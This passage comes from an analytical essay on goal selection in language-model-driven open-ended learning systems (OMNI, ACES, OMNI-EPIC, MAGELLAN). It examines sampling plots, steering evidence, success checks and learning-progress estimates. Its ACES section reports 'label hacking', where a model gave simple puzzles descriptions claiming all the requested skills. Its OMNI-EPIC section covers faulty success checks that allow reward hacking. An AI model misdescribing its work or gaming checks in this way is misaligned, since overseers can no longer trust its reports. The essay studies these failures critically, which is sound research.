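They then tried a simpler selector, which doesn't track changes in the success rate and gives each task a score of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's current success rate on it. This score is highest for tasks that the agent completes half the time. The obvious flaw, in theory, is that a selector based on the success rate alone could keep choosing a task after the agent has nothing left to learn from it. Kanitscheider and colleagues give the example of jungle planks, where an agent that starts in a jungle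 in only 20% of worlds can't succeed more than 20% of the time.

Even so, the simpler selector did significantly better than learning progress in Crafter, and adding OMNI's filter to the simpler selector did not work well. The filter's value therefore depends on which selector it is combined with. Sullivan and colleagues suspect that choosing tasks is unusually easy in Crafter because mastering one task tends to make the next learnable.

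Zhang and colleagues also tested OMNI in BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows short written instructions to find and move objects. OMNI again did significantly better than sampling tasks uniformly or by learning progress alone. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to Crafter, although both are small grid worlds with task lists fixed in advance.

### Sampling plots as a history of selected goals

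The appendices to *OMNI* include plots of the probability of sampling each task during training. These plots are among the most direct published records of the goals that early systems using a language model selected over time.

The plots show the probability of selecting each task, not the number of times it was selected. If a task has a 2% chance of selection, the agent will receive it about 20 times in 1,000 assignments, but the count in an actual run might be 15 or 25. This difference hardly affects the mix of goals over a long run, but it could matter for a rare task that the agent learned from a few lucky attempts.

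It's harder to tell from the plots why a task's probability is low. The agent may be making little learning progress on it, or GPT-3 may have judged it boring. In an invented example, an interesting task with almost no learning progress might have a weight of 0.0005, and the filter might cut the weight of a boring task with plenty of progress from 0.5 to 0.0005. The two tasks' lines would look the same on the plot.

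Anyone with the success curves can separate these cases by recalculating learning progress and working out what the sampling weight would have been without the filter. The difference between that weight and the published one is the filter's contribution. OMNI is one of the few systems in which researchers could measure how much of a change in selected goals is due to competence and how much is due to a language model's judgment.

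### Did people steer the agents?

Adding the filter changed which goals the program selected and raised the number of tasks learned from 55 to 82. The comparison mainly shows that an agent's goals change when a different selector picks them. Although the filter is supposed to represent what people find interesting, the result is not strong evidence of steerability, because no person asked for anything different in the two conditions.

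The filter may not need a model of human interests to produce this result. In another test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model's judgments with a filter based on embeddings, the vectors Voyager uses to search its skill library. On the repetitive tasks, this filter did about as well as OMNI. Recognising that "collect seven coal" resembles "collect eight coal" was apparently enough. A language model may be more useful for recognising boring tasks that are worded very differently from one another, but the main Crafter result doesn't depend on that ability.

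One appendix experiment is closer to a test of steering. The researchers used a task set with more learnable tasks than the main Crafter list and edited the prompt for the interestingness model. The edit changed which tasks the filter selected, and the number of tasks learned rose from 307 to 393.

This is decent evidence that the wording of the prompt matters. It is weaker evidence about how precisely people can control the agent, because the aim was to help it learn more tasks, not to move it towards a chosen subject. We can't tell from an increase of 86 learned tasks whether the agent also dropped tasks its users would have wanted to keep.

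It is also unclear whose interests the filter represents. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people and 12 language models to rate how interesting they found a small set of school maths problems. They measured agreement with *R*², which is 1 when one set of average ratings perfectly predicts another. Agreement between the models and people ranged from roughly 0.48 to 0.78, compared with 0.72 between two halves of the human group, so the best models predicted people's average ratings very well.

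The models were much worse at reproducing the range of opinion. The ratings from two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart on a 100-point scale, while individual models were between 12.4 and 21.9 points from the human ratings. Mishra and colleagues reduced this distance to about the human level by pooling several models, but OMNI's Crafter filter uses only one.

The models also tended to rate difficult problems as interesting. The average *R*² between a person's own ratings of difficulty and interest was 0.47, but for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, it was 0.9 or higher. If GPT-3 had the same tendency in Crafter, its judgements of interest would partly duplicate the information in the success rates. Whether it did is very uncertain, because the study used newer models and maths problems instead of game tasks.

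An interestingness model is therefore a poor substitute for direction from a particular person. If a user has an unusual preference, such as wanting the agent to spend its time collecting coal, a model of average opinion would tend to direct the agent elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues suggested using human feedback to improve the model's judgments but did not test this.

A basic test of whether the prompt steers goal selection would take little compute, because the interestingness model doesn't need the agent to act. Researchers could give the model success rates from a finished run with two different prompts and compare the resulting sampling weights. This would isolate the prompt's effect on the selected goals, since the agent's competence would be the same in both cases. They would need further training runs only to find out whether the prompt also changed what the agents achieved.

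### When GPT-4 adds the tasks

The third experiment used AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms, and had no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 added new tasks during training and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. OMNI's agents learned 13 tasks, compared with two for agents trained using learning progress alone and none for those trained with uniform sampling.

These numbers are harder to compare than those from Crafter, where every agent was tested on the same tasks. In AI2-THOR, Zhang and colleagues tested each agent only on tasks that had come up in its own training, so the test tasks depended on the training method. For example, two agents that could only open a fridge and pick up a mug would have identical skills, but if the first had sampled those two tasks and the second had sampled only slicing bread and making coffee, the first would score two and the second zero.

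As with LMA3's archive, a task's absence from the record doesn't show that the agent can't do it. An AI2-THOR agent might be able to complete tasks from another agent's list, but finding out would require testing it on those tasks.

Because the task list grows, average success rates are hard to compare over time, even within one run. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on five tasks, and GPT-4 then adds five that the agent can't do yet. The agent's average success rate drops to 40%, although it does as well as before on the original five. Curves for individual tasks avoid this problem, as long as they mark when each task entered the list.

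How reliable the successes are depends on GPT-4's code. If the code for a task checks the wrong thing, it rewards the agent for the wrong behavior and then counts that behavior as a success in the test. People can at least look for such mistakes by reading the code, whereas a model's one-word verdict doesn't show the reasons behind it.

The saved code would also let researchers make a fairer comparison, provided they had kept the final agents and the starting state of each room. They could pool the tasks from all the methods, remove duplicates, and test every final agent on the whole pool. OMNI-EPIC, a later system, has a language model write the environments themselves as code.

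## Archives of generated puzzles and environments: ACES and OMNI-EPIC (2023 to 2024)

A language model writes every new programming puzzle in ACES and every new simulated world in OMNI-EPIC, using earlier ones from the archive as examples, so a mistake in the archive can spread to new ones. In most of OMNI's experiments, by contrast, the agent practised tasks from a list that people had written in advance.

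Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023) introduced ACES (Autotelic CodE Search) in *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*. They changed it considerably before publishing the final version, *ACES* (2024).

### How ACES sets a target

Each puzzle in ACES is a short Python function that checks an answer. A program solves the puzzle by producing an answer that passes. For example, one puzzle requires a string with 1,000 o's, no two of them adjacent, and a program can solve it by repeating "ho" 1,000 times.

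The archive starts with 155 puzzles from an existing dataset. The 2024 version of ACES then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a target at random from 21,700 combinations of 20 programming skills, such as recursion, hashing and graph theory.
2. It finds the three closest combinations for which the archive already has a puzzle, and takes one puzzle from each.
3. It shows these puzzles to a language model, along with their skills and difficulty scores, and asks for five harder puzzles that need exactly the target skills.
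4. Another model, the solver, tries each new puzzle 50 times, and the computer runs every answer to see whether it passes.
5. ACES discards any puzzle that the solver never solves. A language model writes a short description of each remaining puzzle and then labels the skills it needs. The puzzle enters the archive under those labels.

If the solver succeeds *s* times out of 50, the difficulty score is 100 × (1 − *s*/50). A puzzle it solves once scores 98, and one it always solves scores 0. When ACES chooses an example from a combination with two puzzles of different difficulty, it picks the harder one about 99% of the time.

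The figure of 21,700 matches the number of ways to choose at most five skills from 20. About 71% of these combinations have exactly five skills, and each skill appears in about 23% of them. ACES samples the combinations uniformly throughout a run, so the distribution of its targets can't change.

The solver doesn't learn during the run either, so changes in the archive can't come from changes in its ability. Changes in the archive therefore have fewer possible causes than in Voyager or OMNI. If the puzzles change over time, it is most likely because the language model has different examples in its prompt.

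### Requested and achieved skills

For each puzzle, researchers can compare the skills ACES requested with the skills the puzzle needed. For example, if the target is recursion, hashing and sorting, and the finished puzzle is labeled with hashing, sorting and string manipulation, then recursion is missing and string manipulation is extra. Chang and colleagues similarly distinguished between too little of the requested change and changes nobody requested.

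These pairs measure steering more directly than the records of ELLM, LMA3, Voyager or OMNI. Those systems kept the same main instructions throughout a run, so researchers could study steering only by comparing separate runs. ACES picks a new request at random for each prompt, regardless of what the system has done before.

With enough pairs, researchers could calculate the effect of requesting each skill. If 60% of puzzles needed recursion when ACES included it in the request and 15% needed it when ACES didn't, the request would have raised the share by 45 percentage points. The 15% would show how often the model used recursion without being asked.

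That effect would combine two causes, because the target determines both the examples and the wording of the request. A model could produce a recursion puzzle by imitating a recursive example, without using the list of skills. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to keep the examples the same and change only the list.

Pourcel and colleagues plot the distance between target and achieved skills over time but don't give the values in the text. They also say the assumption that the model can reach its targets is only partially verified.

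This distance could fall without the model becoming easier to steer. As the archive fills up, the three examples tend to come from combinations closer to the target, so the model may get better results by copying them.

The number of skill labels on each puzzle also affects its measured distance from the target. If the distance is the number of skills that appear in only one of the two sets, and the model's puzzles are unrelated to their targets, the distance will average 7.5 when the target and the puzzle each have five skills. If the model switches to simpler puzzles with two skills each, the average falls to 6, even though the puzzles are still unrelated to the five-skill targets. Researchers could correct for this by shuffling the targets among the puzzles and comparing the real distance with the shuffled one.

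Labelling errors have the opposite effect. Pourcel and colleagues checked the labels and found a precision of 0.71 (71% of the assigned labels were right) and a recall of 0.75 (the labeller found 75% of the skills that were needed). At those rates, a puzzle that needed exactly the four requested skills would receive about three correct labels and one wrong one, so it would appear to be about two labels off target even with perfect steering.

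There is some indirect evidence that the targets worked. In the 2023 experiments with GPT-3.5, Pourcel and colleagues compared ACES with a method that asked for variations on existing puzzles without setting a target. ACES spread its puzzles more evenly across the combinations of skills. It also produced more varied puzzles by two of three measures based on embeddings instead of the labels, so labelling errors alone probably don't explain the result.

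### A change that the labels missed

Pourcel and colleagues also read some of the puzzles from the early experiments and noticed that the language model often changed how the work was divided between the checking function and the solution. In the original dataset, the solution does the difficult computation and the checking function tests the answer. In many of the new puzzles, the checking function did the computation and the solution only supplied some inputs.

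This kind of goal drift could easily go unnoticed in the skill labels. A sorting puzzle would still be labeled "sorting" if the sorting moved from the solution to the checking function, although solving it would take much less skill. Pourcel and colleagues suspect the drift was caused by the descriptions in the original examples, which sat inside the checking function but described what the solution should do.

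The labels can also become ambiguous if researchers save them as numbers. The paper's list of 20 skills assigns 0 to string manipulation and 5 to dynamic programming, but the worked labelling example printed after it uses 5 for string manipulation. The example probably comes from an older list. If an archive stored only "5", readers would need the list in use at the time to know which skill it meant.

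### Label hacking

In preliminary experiments, the model that wrote each puzzle also wrote its description. When ACES prompted the model for an unusual combination of skills, it sometimes wrote a simple, generic puzzle and named all the requested skills in the description, whether or not the puzzle needed them. The labeller then assigned those skills to the puzzle. Pourcel and colleagues call this label hacking.

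For example, when asked for a puzzle involving graph theory, hashing and recursion, the model might write one about adding two numbers and describe it as an exercise in all three. The archive would then record a perfect match between the target and the result, so a high match rate might reflect wrong descriptions rather than good steering.

The false labels also spread. A mislabelled puzzle was often one of very few with its combination of skills, so ACES used it as an example whenever it picked a nearby target. The language model then received a simple puzzle with an impressive description and produced more like it.

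Pourcel and colleagues responded by separating the two jobs in the 2024 version. After the solver has found a solution, a language model writes the description from a prompt that doesn't mention the target skills. The labeller then reads the puzzle, the solution and the new description.

This should make label hacking less common but may not eliminate it. The labeller still reads the puzzle's code, and the model that wrote the code knew the target skills and could have named them in a comment. Researchers could test for this by deleting the comments from a sample of puzzles, renaming the variables, and running the labeller again. If many labels changed, the original ones would be suspect.

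Even the early archive would be useful for this if someone had kept the code, because the false labels can be corrected as long as the puzzles survive.

### Puzzles that nobody solved

ACES discards a puzzle when all 50 attempts to solve it fail. Some of these puzzles have no solution, but others are very hard. A solver with a 2% chance of success per attempt fails all 50 about 36% of the time, and at a 1% chance this rises to about 61%.

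The archive therefore lacks many of the hardest puzzles that the solver could have solved, although ACES specifically prompts for hard puzzles. It also overstates the solver's success rate on the hard puzzles it does contain. For example, a puzzle with a true success rate of 1% can enter only with a recorded rate of at least 2%.

These losses can distort the measurement of steering. Suppose ACES prompts the model for 100 puzzles about graph theory, and the model writes 80 about graph theory and 20 about something easier. The solver fails on 60 of the graph theory puzzles and solves the other 40 puzzles. The archive then holds 20 puzzles that match the request and 20 that don't, so the model appears to have followed the request 50% of the time instead of 80%.

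To avoid this error, researchers would have to save and label the unsolved puzzles as well. They would need a slightly different labelling method, because the usual one relies on a working solution.

### How OMNI-EPIC builds its archive

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach from puzzles to environments. The system writes code for a physics simulator in which a small wheeled robot, modelled on R2D2 from *Star Wars*, can drive, turn and jump.

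The archive begins with descriptions of three tasks: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs and kicking a ball into a goal. Each new task goes through these steps:

1. The program picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the most similar ones, up to five that the robot learned and five that it failed.
2. Claude 3 Opus reads these tasks and describes a new one that should be both interesting and learnable.
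3. Claude 3 Opus writes the code for the environment, including the rewards and a success check. If the code doesn't run, it receives the error message and can make up to five repairs.
4. GPT-4o compares the task with the ten most similar tasks in the archive and judges whether it is interesting.
5. An agent practises the task for two million steps, and the success check decides whether it has learned it. After a failure, a language model can revise the task once, for example by changing the rewards or simplifying the world.

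The archive keeps the description and code of each task the agent learned or failed. The published task graphs also show each task's parents, the earlier tasks that were in the prompt when Claude wrote it.

In one published lineage, Claude wrote task 4, a rainbow-coloured bridge with both gaps and moving segments, from two parent tasks. The parents were the bridge with gaps and the later task 1, in which the robot had to cross a bridge whose five segments moved up and down. The agent for task 4 started with a copy of the policy (the learned rule for acting) from task 1 and succeeded after further training.

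This lineage combines two kinds of descent. Claude may have taken the idea for task 4 from the parent tasks in its prompt, and the agent started from the policy learned on task 1. Researchers need a separate record of each, because the task that inspired an idea may not be the one that supplied the policy.

A parent in the prompt is also only a possible influence. Claude could have ignored most of the tasks it received, or it might have generated a moving bridge with gaps without seeing either parent. To test this, researchers could remove one parent from the saved prompt and ask for the task again. Faldor and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, to zero, so a different answer would probably be due to removing the parent.

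### What leaves the archive

Tasks can disappear from the archive in two ways, but the published graphs preserve one of the two groups:

| Outcome for a proposed task | In the archive | In the published graphs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learns it | Yes, as a success | Yes |
| The agent still fails after the revision | Yes, as a failure | Yes |
| GPT-4o judges it uninteresting | No | Yes, marked as discarded |
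| Its code never runs | No | No |

The tasks with broken code probably aren't a random sample. Claude has more chances to make a mistake when it codes a world with many moving parts than when it codes a flat field with a ball, so the most ambitious proposals may be the most likely to be missing from the graphs. If proposals became more ambitious during a run, the graphs would understate the change.

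Claude sees only tasks from the archive, which omits those GPT-4o rejected as uninteresting, so it may propose a rejected idea again. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the system could in principle get stuck proposing tasks that GPT-4o keeps rejecting, although they consider this unlikely. Repeated rejections would be good evidence of what Claude tends to propose, but the archive would not record them.

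### The 200-iteration run

OMNI-EPIC's longest published run has 200 iterations, not counting tasks whose code failed to run. To save time, Faldor and colleagues didn't train the robot in this run and instead assumed that it could learn every task that passed the filter. The graph of the run marks tasks as successfully learned, but those marks are assumptions and can't be used to study competence.

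The assumption is helpful for studying the goal generator. Claude never received a report of failure, so the robot's ability could not have influenced the tasks. Any change in the mix of tasks during the run must have come from the models' tendencies and the contents of the prompts. Faldor and colleagues also published the description and code of every task in the graph, which makes this one of the better records for measuring how proposals drift.

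OMNI-EPIC reports that the generated tasks became very different from the three starting ones. Later tasks included a dodgeball arena, a restaurant where the robot clears tables, and many worlds with moving platforms, buttons and levers. The paper treats these new elements as evidence of the system's creativity.

Some of the elements may have come from the prompt, which gave Claude a set of example environments as well as tasks from the archive. The examples in the paper include a boat that moves when the robot presses a button and a door that opens when the robot touches a lever. Worked examples seem to have influenced the goals in ELLM and LMA3 too, so a comparison with the starting tasks alone probably exaggerates how much the system invented.

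The long run also raises a question about how well the prompt steers Claude. The published prompt tells Claude not to suggest tasks that require grabbing, picking up, carrying or stacking objects, which the robot can't do. Yet at least four of the tasks printed from the long run require this. In one, the robot has to pick up bricks, metal and planks from a construction site and put them in the right bins.

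Claude may have ignored the rule, or Faldor and colleagues may have added it after the long run. A dated copy of the prompt would show which happened. Because the run assumed success, the archive would have recorded the robot as able to do all four.

The construction site task shows why researchers need the code as well as the description. The code counts a piece of debris as "picked up" as soon as the robot touches it, and as "placed" when the debris then touches the correct bin. The bins are solid boxes, so nothing can go inside them. The description is about sorting and carrying, but the robot could pass by pushing 15 objects against three boxes and returning to its starting point. A study would therefore classify this as a carrying task if it used the description, but as a pushing task if it used the code.

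### The runs with training

Faldor and colleagues also did five shorter runs in which they actually trained agents. In the run shown in the main paper, the agents learned 16 tasks and failed six, and GPT-4o judged one task uninteresting.

The agents in this run learned 73% of the 22 tasks they attempted. The median success rate in a separate comparison with five repetitions was 63.2%, so this may have been one of the better runs, although the two figures may not count tasks in the same way. In that comparison, agents that started from scratch instead of from an earlier policy had a median of 36.8%. Starting from an earlier policy therefore seems to help a lot, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

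In the displayed run, Claude appears to have responded to some of the agents' failures. After an agent failed to cross a terrain full of obstacles, Claude proposed a similar course with fewer obstacles. After another agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, the later platform-crossing tasks didn't involve pushing anything across.

Two examples could easily be coincidences, but Faldor and colleagues also tested the idea by removing failed tasks from Claude's prompt. Claude then proposed tasks similar to ones the agents had already failed, and the agents learned only seven tasks. This makes it more likely that reports of failure changed the proposals. Drift in these runs could therefore come from the agents' competence, which was impossible in the 200-iteration run.

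Faldor and colleagues also tested the wording of the instructions. When they removed the requirement that tasks should be learnable, the number of Claude's proposed tasks that the agents learned fell from 16 to zero. This appears to be strong evidence that the prompt can steer the system.

However, the published prompts differ in other ways. The new one also included the instruction to "design rich environments with a large number of diverse objects and terrains", which could have made the tasks harder by itself. The experiment shows that the prompt matters, but not that the word "learnable" was responsible.

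Faldor and colleagues also go beyond their evidence when they conclude that the starting tasks don't have much influence. They base this on the fact that all five training runs began with the same three tasks and led to very different environments. Because the starting tasks never changed, the experiment can't measure their influence. The differences between runs do show that chance has a large effect, so anyone who wants to test steering in OMNI-EPIC will need several runs for each instruction.

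### Checking the recorded successes

OMNI-EPIC's success checks are code, like those in OMNI's AI2-THOR experiment, and at least one contains a clear mistake. In task 25 of the displayed run, the robot is supposed to push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall. The check only tests whether the robot is touching the wall, so a robot that drove around the box and bumped into the wall would pass.

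Faldor and colleagues argue that a separate success check is less vulnerable to reward hacking, in which an agent earns rewards without doing the intended task, because the agent doesn't train on the check. This is reasonable in general, but it doesn't help when the same model makes the same mistake in both the reward code and the check. In task 25, the reward code also gives a bonus for "jumping on the wall" as soon as the robot touches it, so the agent would learn to do what the faulty check accepts.

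To estimate how common such errors are, Faldor and colleagues showed videos of the robot's attempts to 50 people and asked whether it had completed each task. The participants agreed with the success detector 72.7% of the time.

It's hard to tell how reliable the archive is, because the paper gives only the overall rate. For example, if the detector passed 73 of 100 attempts and people disagreed with it on 27, between 0% and 37% of the recorded successes would be wrong, depending on how many of the disagreements were false successes rather than missed ones.

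In the displayed run, the detector passed 16 of its 22 attempted tasks, or 72.7%, the same as the agreement rate. If the study used one video for each of these tasks, a participant who answered "yes" every time would have agreed with the detector exactly that often. The match may be a coincidence, but an agreement rate needs to be compared with what simple guessing would produce.

The participants could also be wrong. They watched short videos, while the code had the exact position of every object, so they might have missed a ball crossing a line that the code correctly detected. Researchers could find out which judgment was right by replaying the disputed attempts and reading the code's checks.

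### Cell coverage and ANNECS-OMNI

Faldor and colleagues used two measures to show that OMNI-EPIC keeps producing new tasks. The first, cell coverage, measures variety. They turned each task's description and code into an embedding, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, and divided the resulting map into a grid. Coverage is the number of cells that contain at least one task. The main grid has 2,500 cells (50 by 50), so 200 tasks could fill at most 8% of them.

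The second measure, ANNECS-OMNI, adapts an older one called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. ANNECS counts the tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard when the system created them and that the system eventually solved. ANNECS-OMNI also requires a language model to rate the task as interesting compared with the tasks already solved.

The study compared the full system with two controls, one without the archive and one without the request for interesting tasks or the interestingness filter. It measured coverage over three runs of each version in which success was assumed, and ANNECS-OMNI over five runs of each with training. The full system scored significantly higher than both controls on both measures, and its ANNECS-OMNI score kept rising throughout the runs. The paper plots the scores as curves and doesn't give exact values in the text.

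The evidence for the coverage result is weaker than reported. Faldor and colleagues give a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a difference this large would occur less than 5% of the time if the versions were equally good. With three runs on each side, the exact form of their test can't produce a value that low. Even if all three runs of the full system beat all three runs of a control, that ordering would happen by chance one time in 20, which is exactly 5%. A common approximation gives a value just under 0.05, which may explain the claim. The ANNECS-OMNI comparison doesn't have this problem because it has five runs on each side.

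ANNECS-OMNI has a different weakness. The full system removes uninteresting tasks before training, and the measure then uses a language model to judge whether the remaining ones are interesting. Faldor and colleagues found that every task the full system learned met this extra condition, but the earlier filtering makes a good result almost inevitable.

Like LMA3's diversity curves, neither measure can show whether the mix of goals has drifted. In the following invented runs, the agent learns all 100 tasks, each task fills a new square, and the language model finds them all interesting:

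| | First 50 tasks | Last 50 tasks | Cell coverage | ANNECS-OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady run | 25 bridges, 25 ball games | 25 bridges, 25 ball games | Rises from 50 to 100 squares | Rises from 50 to 100 |
| Drifting run | 50 bridges | 50 ball games | Rises from 50 to 100 squares | Rises from 50 to 100 |

The second run switched completely from bridges to ball games, but its curves are identical to those of the first. The final archives could be identical too, since only the order of the tasks differs.

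Conversely, coverage can stay flat while an agent's goals change. This happens if the agent has already filled the squares for bridges and ball games and then returns to bridges alone. Both measures accumulate over the whole run, so old tasks still count even if the system never proposes anything like them again.

OMNI-EPIC's published graphs colour each task by when the system generated it, so readers can compare early tasks with late ones. This comparison is the basis for calculating drift in an archive.

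### One policy for each task

OMNI-EPIC's records are least useful for studying how an agent's abilities change. Faldor and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task, so no single agent learned them all, although the prompt describes the archive as a list of tasks that "the robot" has learned. The policy for task 4 started as a copy of the policy for task 1, and training it left the original unchanged.

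The archive therefore records one final result for each task, not a series of success rates for one agent. The policy for task 4 may no longer be able to cross the simpler bridge in task 1, but the archive would still list task 1 as learned because the old policy still exists. Researchers also can't calculate learning progress from a single result.

Faldor and colleagues plot the percentage of attempted tasks that the agents learned, and it falls over the course of a run. The set of tasks was also changing, as in OMNI's AI2-THOR experiment. Policies trained from scratch on the same tasks fell further behind the agents, which suggests that the tasks became harder, not that the agents got worse.

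Researchers could recover part of the missing history if they had saved all the policies. The displayed run produced 16 learned tasks, so testing every policy on every task would take 256 tests. The most useful tests would compare policies in a single line of descent, such as the policy for task 1 and the copy that later learned task 4. Testing both on the first bridge would show whether the later training had damaged the earlier skill.

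## Predicted competence and learning progress: MAGELLAN and HERAKLES (2025)

OMNI-EPIC trained a separate policy for each task, so its archive can't show one agent getting better or worse. MAGELLAN trains one language-model agent on a very large set of goals and predicts the agent's chance of success at each, including goals it has never tried.

People supply all of these goals, and the agent only chooses which ones to practise. MAGELLAN's records therefore can't show what a goal generator tends to propose, but they are well suited to studying how an agent's competence changes its choices.

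Gaven and colleagues built MAGELLAN because the usual ways of measuring learning progress work badly with large goal spaces. Testing the agent on every goal takes too many attempts. With 10,000 goals, ten attempts at each would take 100,000 episodes, and the results would soon be out of date. Researchers can save time by measuring one success rate per group of goals, but the measurements then depend on how well they group the goals.

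### How the estimator works

MAGELLAN replaces these tests with a predictor that learns from the agent's ordinary practice:

1. After each episode, the program saves the goal *g*, the starting situation *s*, and the outcome *r*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It keeps the 5,000 most recent entries.
2. A language model reads a description of the goal and the situation. A small network attached to it turns the result into a predicted probability of success, *C*_θ(*s*, *g*), where θ stands for the predictor's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).
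3. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the average of −[*r* ln *C* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *C*)] over the saved entries. This penalty is large when the predictor was confident and wrong.
4. It saves a copy of the weights and keeps the 100 most recent copies.
5. To estimate absolute learning progress, it compares the current predictor with the oldest copy:

ALP(*g*) = |*C*_now(*s*, *g*) − *C*_old(*s*, *g*)|.

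The program usually favours goals with high absolute learning progress and sometimes picks one at random.

As an invented example, suppose the goal is "grow rabbit". The oldest copy of the predictor gives the agent a 20% chance of success and the current one gives it 50%, so absolute learning progress is 0.30. The agent tries the goal and succeeds, so the penalty is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Training raises the prediction to 60%, which would reduce the penalty to 0.51 and raise learning progress to 0.40.

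Much later, the agent nearly always grows the rabbit. The current prediction is 0.95, and the oldest copy is now recent enough to predict 0.93. Learning progress has fallen to 0.02, so the agent rarely practises the goal.

The predictor's advantage is that one attempt can change its predictions for many goals. Success with the rabbit might also raise the prediction for "grow goat" from 0.20 to 0.45, because the language model represents the two goals similarly. That goal would then have a learning progress of 0.25, although the agent has never tried it.

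### Predicted and observed competence

The prediction for the goat might be wrong. Observed competence comes from counting successes, but predicted competence comes from a network that has generalised from other goals, so it can rise during a period when the agent never attempted the goal.

The predictor's own learning can also look like learning by the agent. Suppose a goal is impossible, but the untrained predictor gives it a 50% chance of success. After many failures, the prediction falls to zero. The recorded learning progress would reach 0.50 even though the agent's ability never changed, and the agent would return to the impossible goal for a while. This happens because the measure, like OMNI's, ignores the sign of the change and so treats a fall the same as an improvement.

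Researchers need observed success rates from the same period to tell the two apart. They could also test saved copies of the agent, since a saved copy of the predictor only preserves what the program predicted at the time.

Measured learning progress also depends on how far back the "old" copy dates. If the program compared the present with only the last few updates, a slow improvement might be too small to notice, while with a much older copy the agent would keep practising a goal long after mastering it. Learning progress curves from two systems are therefore hard to compare unless both use the same interval.

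*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests testing an agent's performance on a goal after it has had a chance to adapt to that goal, then comparing the results over time. This would detect progress that the usual measure misses, such as when an agent still always fails at first but now needs only a few attempts to learn. The paper leaves the idea for future work, but an agent that used it would probably practise a different mix of goals.

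### Little-Zoo

Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text environment that resembles IMAGINE's world. The agent can grasp things or grow them. Plants need water, herbivores need plants, and carnivores need herbivores, so growing a carnivore takes the longest chain of steps.

About 80% of the goals are impossible, and only 0.1% belong to the hardest category. An agent that picked goals uniformly over 500,000 episodes would spend about 400,000 of them on impossible goals and about 500 on the hardest ones. Many of those 500 would come before it had learned the earlier steps.

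The four methods used for comparison differ in where their success rates come from and how they group goals:

| | One success rate per goal | One success rate per group chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests | Accurate, but needs a huge number of attempts | Needs fewer attempts, and good groups |
| Results of ordinary practice | Cheap, but has no information about untried goals | Cheap, and can cover new goals if experts place them in a group |

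MAGELLAN also uses the results of ordinary practice, but it learns which goals are related instead of relying on experts.

In the main training experiment, Gaven and colleagues ran each agent for 500,000 episodes and repeated this with eight random seeds (different starting points for the program's random choices). They report that only MAGELLAN let the agent fully master the goal space, from grasping objects to the hardest category. The eight seeds make this better evidence than most of the experiments on LMA3, Voyager or OMNI-EPIC provide, but Little-Zoo may suit MAGELLAN unusually well because its goals have short, regular names, and goals with similar names often need similar actions. Generalising would be harder for a language model if "grow rabbit" and "grow goat" required unrelated skills.

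### Predictions for unseen goals

Gaven and colleagues also tested the predictors on goals that the agent had not practised. The mean error in predicted competence was 0.11 for MAGELLAN, 0.53 for tracking each goal separately, and 0.09 for tracking groups chosen by experts.

The 0.53 is not very informative about per-goal tracking in general, because a tracker with no data on a goal can only return a default value, and its error depends on how far that default is from the truth. The comparison with the expert groups is more interesting, because MAGELLAN came close to their accuracy without being given the goal groupings.

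MAGELLAN's error was 0.30 in the hardest category, large enough to confuse a goal the agent reaches half the time with one it reaches 80% of the time. Goals in this category are rare, so the predictor has had few examples to learn from. An overseer might most want reliable predictions here, because this category contains the agent's newest and most advanced abilities.

Errors in competence can lead to larger errors in learning progress, because learning progress is the difference between two predictions. Suppose an agent's true competence rises from 0.40 to 0.50, and each prediction is off by 0.11:

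| Errors | Old prediction | Current prediction | Estimated progress (true value 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both too high | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Old too low, current too high | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Old too high, current too low | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.12 |

The errors cancel in the first row and triple the estimate in the second. In the last row, predicted competence falls although actual competence rises, and the estimate is nearly right only because it uses the absolute value of the change.

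### How practice changes without a change in preferences

Learning progress can completely change what an agent practises even if its instructions, its list of goals and its rule for choosing all stay the same. Take an invented set of 1,000 goals with the same shares of impossible and hardest goals as Little-Zoo. For simplicity, the agent always samples in proportion to learning progress. Each cell gives the learning progress per goal, followed by the category's share of practice:

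| Category | Number of goals | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp objects | 150 | 0.20 (94%) | 0.01 (10%) | 0 (0%) |
| Grow plants | 40 | 0.05 (6%) | 0.30 (83%) | 0.01 (11%) |
| Grow herbivores | 9 | 0 (0%) | 0.10 (6%) | 0.30 (77%) |
| Grow carnivores | 1 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0.40 (11%) |
| Impossible | 800 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |

For plants in the middle period, 40 goals times 0.30 is 12. The same calculation gives 1.5 for grasping and 0.9 for herbivores, so the share for plants is 12 out of 14.4, or 83%.

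The agent follows the same rule for selecting goals throughout, even though the goals it selects shift heavily from objects to animals. Someone who saw only a log of selected goals might mistake this shift for a change in the agent's interests.

Each category's share of practice also depends on how many goals it contains. In the late period, the carnivore goal has the highest learning progress of any goal, but the nine herbivore goals together get about seven times as much practice.

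Small errors also add up over many goals. If the predictor wrongly estimated a learning progress of just 0.01 for each of the 800 impossible goals in the late period, the agent would spend about 70% of its practice on them. In an environment like Little-Zoo, recognising impossible goals may therefore matter more than ranking the possible ones precisely.

Gaven and colleagues published plots of the mix of sampled goals over time, as Zhang and colleagues did for OMNI. To explain a shift in MAGELLAN's plots, researchers need the agent's predictions of its learning progress as well as its success rates, because the agent chose goals using those predictions, which may not match its actual progress.

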